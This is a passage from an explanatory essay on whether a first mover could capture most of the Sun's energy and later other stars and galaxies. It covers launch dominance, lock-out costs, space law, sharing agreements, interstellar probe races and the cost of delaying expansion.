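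Even 20 per cent may be too high. A collector must face the Sun to produce full power. In the asteroid belt, beyond Earth's orbit, a panel facing the Sun also shows most of its surface to Earth. Closer to the Sun, it would be edge-on to Earth at only two points in each orbit. The collectors would also give off heat. As Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) recounts, Dyson suggested looking for the infrared glow of such swarms around other stars, and finding one around our own would be far easier. The preparations would be even harder to hide, because most of the machines do not exist and developing them might take a larger effort than the Apollo programme.

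Rivals with the same technology would probably not wait and let a competitor gain a one-year lead, especially if that lead were very valuable. Machines that can copy themselves in space could presumably also do so on Earth, so every country that had them would already be expanding as fast as possible.

However, countries with the same technology might use it differently. Those competing for survival on Earth might put everything into factories at home, because equipment sent to the asteroids would bring nothing back for years. A weaker country could accept slower growth at home and invest heavily in space. A mining company might also have most of the equipment needed for a swarm before anyone thought of building one. If it started five years before its rivals and doubled its collectors every eight months, it would have 181 times as many as a rival starting with the same number it had, and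 could end up with more than 99 per cent of the Sun's energy.

This seems the most plausible way for a large gap to open, since it needs no secrecy. But the company would expand in full view for years, under the laws of some government on Earth, and rivals could start later with far more money. A rival that invested 25 times as much at the start would make up for about three years of delay.

### Building closer to the Sun

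An actor that occupies an orbit can still lose its sunlight, because someone else can build closer to the Sun and shade the original collectors. At half the distance from the Sun, a newcomer needs only a quarter of the area to block the same light. The first mover could then move closer still.

Heat would eventually stop this race. A flat black plate that radiates from both sides reaches about 530 kelvin at Mercury's distance from the Sun, 750 kelvin at half that distance and 1,060 kelvin at a quarter. Solar cells would fail well before the plate melted, though mirrors might survive. The builder with the most heat-resistant design would have the advantage, whether or not it arrived first.

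Shading therefore makes it less likely that several owners could share the Sun peacefully, but it also weakens the claim that the first mover would keep what it took. A latecomer with better materials could take the light without capturing any of the first mover's collectors. The first mover would have to use force to stop this, so its hold on the sunlight would depend on its weapons as well as its head start.

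### Launch capacity

A country with most of the rockets could also begin with most of the equipment. American payloads made up 85 per cent of the roughly 3,000 tons launched into orbit worldwide in 2025, according to Black Enterprise's *SpaceX's Market Share In The Commercial Space Launch Industry* (2026), and most of them were satellites for SpaceX's internet service. Forethought's November podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) suggests that SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying.

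Starship would have to fly very often for launched mass to reach that share. Other countries launched about 450 tons in 2025. If they launched no more than that, 60 Starship flights a year, each carrying 100 tonnes, would raise the American share to about 95 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take more than 400. But other countries are also expanding. Daily Maverick reports that China has to launch about 6,500 satellites by 2032 to keep its rights to one planned network.

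Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Davidson discussed several ways an early lead in launches might grow. Frequent flights give engineers more chances to test designs and learn from failures. The same experience would improve robots for work in space. Local production would help even more, because nobody has to launch equipment made from lunar or asteroid material. A lunar plant that makes 95 per cent of its own mass gains 20 tonnes of equipment for every tonne of imported parts, so a rival without such a plant would have to launch 20 times as much to keep up.

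Controlling 99 per cent of launch capacity would not by itself keep rivals out of space. If a rival used the other 1 per cent to land its own self-expanding equipment, and both industries then grew equally fast, the rival would end up with 1 per cent of the Sun's energy, about 200 billion times what people use today. It would be much weaker than the leader but richer than any country has ever been.

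### Scarce orbits and lunar sites

Some valuable locations near Earth are scarce, even though sunlight is abundant. Certain orbits around Earth provide five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the ground does, and a few sites near the Moon's poles have both long periods of sunlight and ice nearby. A leader could fill the best orbits with data centres and put its factories on the best lunar sites before rivals arrived.

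Current rules partly reward moving first. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, gives priority to operators that file early, if they launch enough satellites by a deadline. A country with most of the world's rockets can meet those deadlines more easily than its competitors. Besides SpaceX's application for a million data-centre satellites, Starcloud has applied for 88,000, and a startup called Orbital wants 100,000.

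*Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) estimates the cost to a latecomer of "soft lock-out", in which the leader takes the best orbits and sites without using force. Building a comparable presence in space would cost the latecomer an extra $49–73 billion, or 5 to 7 per cent of a project costing about $1 trillion. That would hardly deter a government that thought control of the solar system was at stake.

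### Keeping rivals on the ground

A leader could exclude rivals more completely by shooting down their rockets. Stone and colleagues call this "hard lock-out" and consider a network of armed satellites that would destroy rockets soon after launch. They estimate the network would cost $150–390 billion to set up and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford this and is already working on a similar missile-defence system, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of around $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

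The political theorist Everett Dolman argued in his 2002 book *Astropolitik* that control of Earth orbit would bring dominance on Earth. As far as Stone and colleagues know, they are the first to estimate the cost of locking rivals out of space. Their estimate covers today's fixed launch sites, so building more sites or launching from ships would make a blockade more expensive. Rivals could also launch many rockets at once, attack the satellites or threaten war on Earth. Parrack and Davidson add that rivals could use jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on the leader's own launch sites.

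Strikes on the leader's launch sites might work best while its industry in space still needed parts from Earth. The leader's blockade would have to last until that industry could supply itself and had outgrown everyone on Earth. Starting from one square kilometre of collectors, this would take about 13 years at one doubling every eight months. Throughout, the leader would have to keep its weapons effective against rivals whose own AI and industry were improving rapidly.

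Shooting down a rocket would also be an act of war, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons. A satellite network that can stop space launches might also stop nuclear missiles, which would give rivals a reason to attack before the network was finished. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

Filling Earth orbit with debris would be a cruder way to keep others out. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Moorhouse concluded that even severe accidental debris would probably not stop rockets from leaving Earth. A rocket passes through the crowded orbits in minutes, while satellites stay there for years and would suffer most of the damage. Moorhouse was somewhat more worried about someone spreading debris deliberately, particularly if they already had a self-sufficient base elsewhere.

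Other countries would notice preparations on such a scale, and launch sites are hard to hide and easy to attack. Rivals could also launch their own spacecraft before the debris became too dense, shield their rockets, or form an alliance against the country responsible. A country strong enough to defeat all of these responses might not need the debris. Stone and colleagues later described the strategy as ineffective.

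They estimate about a 5 per cent chance that hard lock-out gives a first mover a decisive strategic advantage, an 85 per cent chance of a large lead that a well-funded follower could still recover from, and a 10 per cent chance that power in space reflects power on Earth. These are judgements, and it is unclear how long a lead would stay recoverable. While most sunlight is still uncollected, a follower can catch up by growing faster. Once the leader's collectors catch most of it, the follower would need the leader's consent, better materials for building closer to the Sun, or a war.

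### What the law allows

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined. It bars countries from claiming sovereignty over any part of outer space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but not conventional weapons, so armed satellites could be legal as long as no one fired their weapons.

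The law is less clear on whether anyone can own material taken from an asteroid. A 2015 American law, the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, allows US citizens to own and sell resources they extract in space, while stating that the United States claims no sovereignty over any celestial body. Under the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and its partners introduced in 2020, extracting resources is likewise not in itself national appropriation, and countries can announce "safety zones" around their operations to prevent interference.

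Critics reply that mining is the kind of use the treaty forbids as a basis for ownership. So far practice has favoured the miners. Japan and the United States have brought back asteroid samples and kept them with little objection, and companies such as AstroForge have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. But small samples taken for research are poor evidence of how governments would react to a company that took a whole asteroid. If a company may own everything it digs up, and it digs up the whole asteroid, then owning the ore is the same as owning the asteroid.

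Orbits around the Sun are even less regulated. No agency allocates them for collecting energy, and nobody objects when a space probe near the Sun runs on solar power. A swarm that filled every useful orbit might count as appropriation by occupation, even if its owner never claimed the orbits. The treaty also requires countries to show "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult before activities that might cause harmful interference. Shading another country's collectors would presumably count as harmful interference, but the duty to consult does not give the other country a veto.

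Nautilus' *Is the Privatization of Space Sustainable?* (2026) suggests that space law may need updating as commercial activity grows. In *Why current space race could turn fatal if we don't agree on new rules*, the space-law scholar Cassandra Steer compares the 1967 treaty to a constitution because it sets out lasting principles but needs detailed rules beneath it, which governments could change more easily. A limit on how much sunlight one owner may take would be one such rule.

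### Sharing the Sun or delaying claims

Without agreed rules, everyone has a reason to hurry. Forethought points out in a discussion of space settlement that people who can keep whatever they grab and defend may waste resources in the rush to claim more. In the solar system, they could build collectors before anyone had agreed where to put them, or devote much of their output to weapons to guard them.

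The leader would lose little in absolute terms by sharing. If every person now alive had an equal share of the Sun's output, each would have about 2,400 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. A country that expected to take 90 per cent could give up half of that and still have trillions of times more than it uses now. Governments that don't yet know who will lead should find an agreement to share attractive, because it protects them if they lose. They may still refuse if they care mainly about being stronger than their rivals, since no division can make every country stronger than the others.

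Countries could also delay claims until they had agreed on shares. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would settle its largest moral questions before spreading to the stars. Waiting a few decades would waste almost none of the Sun's remaining lifetime of about five billion years. But at one doubling every eight months, a country that cheated while the others waited would need to build for only about two years to secure 90 per cent of the sunlight. Any delay would therefore need inspections. Moorhouse suggests inspecting launches for dangerous cargoes of debris, much as international inspectors monitor nuclear materials. The same inspectors could also look for self-copying equipment.

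A more modest proposal is to make today's rules on asteroid mining, manufacturing in space and orbital solar power more inclusive, since rules for a swarm would probably develop from them. Parrack and Davidson consider how these possibilities might affect a wider bargain between the United States and China. China might want guaranteed access to space in exchange for concessions on AI or industry, while the United States might prefer to make a deal while it has a large lead in launches.

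But treaties may not bind a dominant country. Any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice, so that it could build missile defences. Other countries could do little about that, and could do even less against a country that controlled most of the Sun's energy.

An agreement would be stronger if it gave each party its own working industry in space, because the others would not have to rely on the leader's promise to share later. The parties could own the first factories jointly, or agree to start at the same time with equipment in fixed proportions. Each would then have the means to defend its share. They would have to arrange this before anyone was far ahead, since after four years of growth at the rate in the informal argument, a latecomer would need 80 times the leader's original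 investment to match the leader's industry.

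## Expansion to other stars and the speed-of-light limit

Once a swarm catches most of the Sun's light, an economy can get much more energy only by going to other stars. No spacecraft can travel faster than light, so growth then depends on travel speed more than on how quickly factories copy themselves. If settlers spread in all directions at a speed v, after t years they have reached every star in a sphere of volume

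V = (4/3)π(vt)³

Settlers spreading in all directions must increase the radius of their settled sphere by 26 per cent to double its volume. At half the speed of light, a sphere 100 light-years in radius takes 52 years to grow the necessary 26 light-years, and one 1,000 light-years in radius takes 520 years to grow 260. An economy that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in ten years, but settlers moving at this speed need 1,800 years to expand from 100 light-years to 1,000, which increases the volume a thousandfold.

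Growth within the Milky Way is even slower because the galaxy's disc is only about 1,000 light-years thick. Once settlers have filled that thickness, they can only spread sideways, so their territory grows with the square of time.

Factories that copy themselves quickly still speed up expansion if settlers stop to build along the way. Suppose settlers fly 10 light-years at a time at half the speed of light and spend 40 years building at each stop before they launch again. Their average speed, including stops, is one-sixth of the speed of light. If building takes four years, the average rises to about two-fifths of the speed of light.

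### Probes to other galaxies

In the second half of their paper, Armstrong and Sandberg avoid most intermediate stops by launching probes directly at every galaxy within reach. A coasting probe uses no fuel, so the main effect of a more distant target is a longer trip. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself from local material. They assume that the replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They point out that the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can grow into trees that make more acorns. Their upper limit for the replicator's mass is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design for a self-copying starship.

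Launchers near the Sun accelerate the probes, which therefore carry fuel only for braking. The ratio of a probe's mass at launch to the mass of its replicator is

m₀/m₁ = e^(artanh(v/c)/u)

where v is the probe's speed, c is the speed of light, artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and u measures how much braking the rocket gets from its fuel. For a fusion rocket u is 0.084. At 80 per cent of light speed artanh(v/c) is 1.10, so the ratio is about 450,000, and a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of roughly 14 tonnes.

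| Speed | Braking rocket | Probe mass | Distance reached (light-years) | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light | Fission | 35 t | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light | Fusion | 15 t | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| 99% of light | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

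The last column assumes a complete swarm that turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power, and launchers that waste half of that power. The longest of the three times, six hours, is only the time needed to collect the energy for launching. Most of the flights would take billions of years. On arrival, each replicator would build a new swarm and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy, so two or three generations could reach every star.

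The expansion of the universe limits how far probes can travel, because it carries distant galaxies away and slows coasting probes relative to the galaxies they pass. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light would get 86 per cent farther if it stopped to refuel and regained its original speed every billion years. That would bring about 6.5 times as many galaxies within reach.

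### Braking, dust and copying

The launch energy is proportional to the replicator's mass. The six hours would become eight days for a one-kilogram replicator and 11,400 years for a 500-tonne one, which is still short compared with the flights.

The braking estimate is more sensitive, because u is in the exponent. If u were a fifth lower for the fusion rocket, each probe would have to be 26 times as heavy. Sandberg's later report uses a u of 0.119 for fusion, which would reduce the probe's mass to about 300 kilograms. For fission, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the rocket gets 90 per cent of the theoretical energy from its uranium, and they concede that their claim to be cautious is weakest here. But they ignore ways of braking without fuel, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field.

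Dust could stop the fastest probes. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and they round this up to 40. The number rises exponentially with dust density, so with ten times as many dangerous grains it would be 31^10, or hundreds of trillions.

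They also assume that a probe can fold up until its cross-section is one square centimetre. At the density of water, a 5-kilogram probe would then be 50 metres long and a 15-tonne probe 150 kilometres long. Heavy probes could be shorter and wider if they carried shields, but shields add mass.

The calculation shows that energy is unlikely to be the obstacle, but it is weak evidence that anyone could build the probes. Although extra energy can make up for a heavier probe, it can't make up for a replicator that fails to copy itself. Even Borgue and Hein's 70-kilogram asteroid probe needs chips from Earth, whereas a 30-gram replicator would have to copy itself without any supplied parts, after drifting through space for billions of years.

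### Who arrives first

If two groups leave from the same place at the same speed, the first to leave arrives everywhere first, even if it left only a day earlier. If it sends a probe to every star and whoever arrives first keeps the star, the second group gets no stars. The formula for head starts under steady growth therefore does not apply to this kind of expansion.

For groups that start far apart, the leader's relative advantage shrinks over time. With a ten-year head start, the leader's territory is 37 per cent larger than the follower's a century after the leader's launch, but only 3 per cent larger after a thousand years.

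A faster follower can overtake. If it leaves d years later, it passes the leader at a distance of

L = d / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

light-years, where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the leader and the follower as fractions of light speed. A probe that leaves ten years late at 0.8 passes one travelling at 0.5 about 13 light-years out. At the density of stars near the Sun, the leader would reach only about 40 of them first.

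| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Overtaking distance after a 10-year delay | After a 1,000-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 13 light-years | 1,300 light-years |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 42 light-years | 4,200 light-years |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1,100 light-years | 110,000 light-years |

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a leader traveling at 99% of the speed of light with a thousand-year head start could reach nearly all of it before a follower traveling at 99.9%. The follower would still reach most other galaxies first.

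Speed depends on resources, so an economic lead in the solar system can make up for a late start. Sandberg considers a group that turns a fraction f of its material into probes and converts the rest completely into energy for launching them. Their speed is then

v = c√(1 − f²)

A group that uses half its material for probes launches them at 87 per cent of light speed. A rival with ten times as much material could build the same probes from a twentieth of it and launch them at 99.9 per cent. Over 1,000 light-years, the rival could leave 150 years later and still arrive first. Sandberg concludes that the group with the most resources wins if each side can see what the other is doing. A poorer group would have to surprise the richer one or gamble on a few targets.

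The poorer group could also collect resources from nearby stars first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group flies straight to a star 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A group that would otherwise be slower can spend some years gathering material nearby, put it all into a faster launch, and arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it has to start the long flight within about 40 years, so it must be able to use the new material quickly. The first group could have done the same.

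### When to wait for a faster ship

The chance of being overtaken gives travellers a reason to stay at home until ships improve. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap and calculated when to leave. If a trip would take τ years now and ship speeds double every h years, someone who leaves after t years arrives after

t + τ / 2^(t/h)

years in total. Waiting another year makes sense if it shortens the trip by more than a year, which is true as long as the trip would take more than h/0.693 years. After that, waiting costs more time than it saves.

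Kennedy's example was a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, with speeds rising by 1.4 per cent a year. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) gives the shortest total time as 712 years. By the formula, about 640 of those years are spent waiting to depart.

Heller found much faster progress in the historical record. From a steam locomotive in 1804 to the Voyager 1 spacecraft in 2015, top speeds doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, a trip that takes less than about 22 years is not worth postponing. Travellers facing a 100-year trip would arrive soonest by waiting 33 years, after which the trip would take 22 years.

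Speeds cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, but a robotic economy might approach that limit sooner. If top speeds doubled every year, travellers following the formula would wait until a trip took less than 17 months. No ship can reach even the nearest star that quickly, so they would wait until ships were close to their maximum speed. Starting from Voyager's speed, ships would reach that point in about 14 years.

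For very distant targets, tiny improvements in speed are worth waiting for. Over a billion light-years, a probe that is faster by one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Sandberg suggests that rivals might therefore all wait until their technology stops improving. The richest group would then win, which gives the others a reason to leave early and in secret.

### A race that rewards spending on expansion

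In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what kind of settlers would lead such a race after many generations. He assumed that nobody enforces claims to empty stars, that the first settlers to reach a star keep it, and that colonies differ in how they behave. In his model, each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards new stars.

Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives the trip, so it founds ten new colonies on average. Some colonies could launch sooner, or build fewer but faster seeds, and accept fewer descendants in exchange. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until the colonies at the frontier give up everything else for speed and, on average, only one of each colony's seeds survives.

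Hanson's settlers would also put far more resources into making tougher seeds. If a trillion ordinary seeds had to leave for one to survive, halving the rate of loss along the way would reduce the number to a million, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed. The settlers do not launch until growth at home slows, since waiting lets them send many more seeds. But they then move on quickly, leaving many stars behind the frontier unused.

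Armstrong and Sandberg object that this selection needs many short hops. If probes fly directly to distant galaxies, only two or three generations separate the first launch from the last colony, so behaviour has little time to change. Sandberg adds that extra speed is useful only up to a limit. At 99.7 per cent of light speed, gas in the Milky Way would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron.

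The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) compares two hypothetical neighbouring civilisations, one that fills star systems with happy people and one that cares only about expanding. The second should have only a small advantage if a few hours of a star's output can launch all the probes. Sandberg sees one way the race could still waste a lot, which is that rivals that had reached the maximum speed might keep sending extra probes in the hope that one of theirs would arrive first.

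### Defending and agreeing on claims

Hanson's result also depends on there being no enforceable claims. He thought they would be hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of light speed. Sandberg assumes that owners can defend a star by threatening to destroy its resources if anyone attacks. An invader would then have spent energy on the journey and gained nothing. The threat would deter an invader that wanted the resources, but not one that only wanted to deny them to the owner.

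Rivals could also divide the galaxies before launching. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". Sandberg thinks the rivals would need to agree on ground rules before their colonies lost contact, because nobody could enforce rules afterwards. If all the probes came from one place, their builders could put the rules into the replicators, which would then have to copy the rules as reliably as they copied their own parts.

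Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group might send "police probes" to most galaxies to stop anyone from escaping its control. Without the probes, a group that broke an agreement and fled fast enough could settle where nobody could ever catch it. But the probes would also give whoever controlled them the power that the agreement was supposed to divide.

### What a year's delay costs

Negotiating such an agreement could take a long time, but the universe expands slowly enough that little would be lost by waiting. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent at light speed today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. (His number is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because they count only bright galaxies.) About three of these galaxies move permanently out of reach each year, so a year's delay loses one part in 5 billion of the reachable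 volume.

A delay of a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. These percentages are nearly the same for any travel speed above 2 per cent of light speed. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would be within reach.

Ord argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what people do in each galaxy, by even one part in 5 billion. Better engines could justify much longer delays. In Armstrong and Sandberg's table, raising spacecraft speed from 50 to 80 per cent of light speed multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by 6.6, which would more than make up for a delay of 10 billion years.

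Waiting is far more dangerous for a group with a rival at the same starting point. If both can travel equally fast, a group that leaves a year late could lose every galaxy, instead of the three it would lose without a rival. An agreed delay would therefore need inspections here too, although the rivals as a whole would lose almost nothing by waiting.

Ord calculated his figures assuming that dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. If the acceleration ended, distant galaxies would no longer become permanently unreachable, and the loss from waiting would be even smaller.
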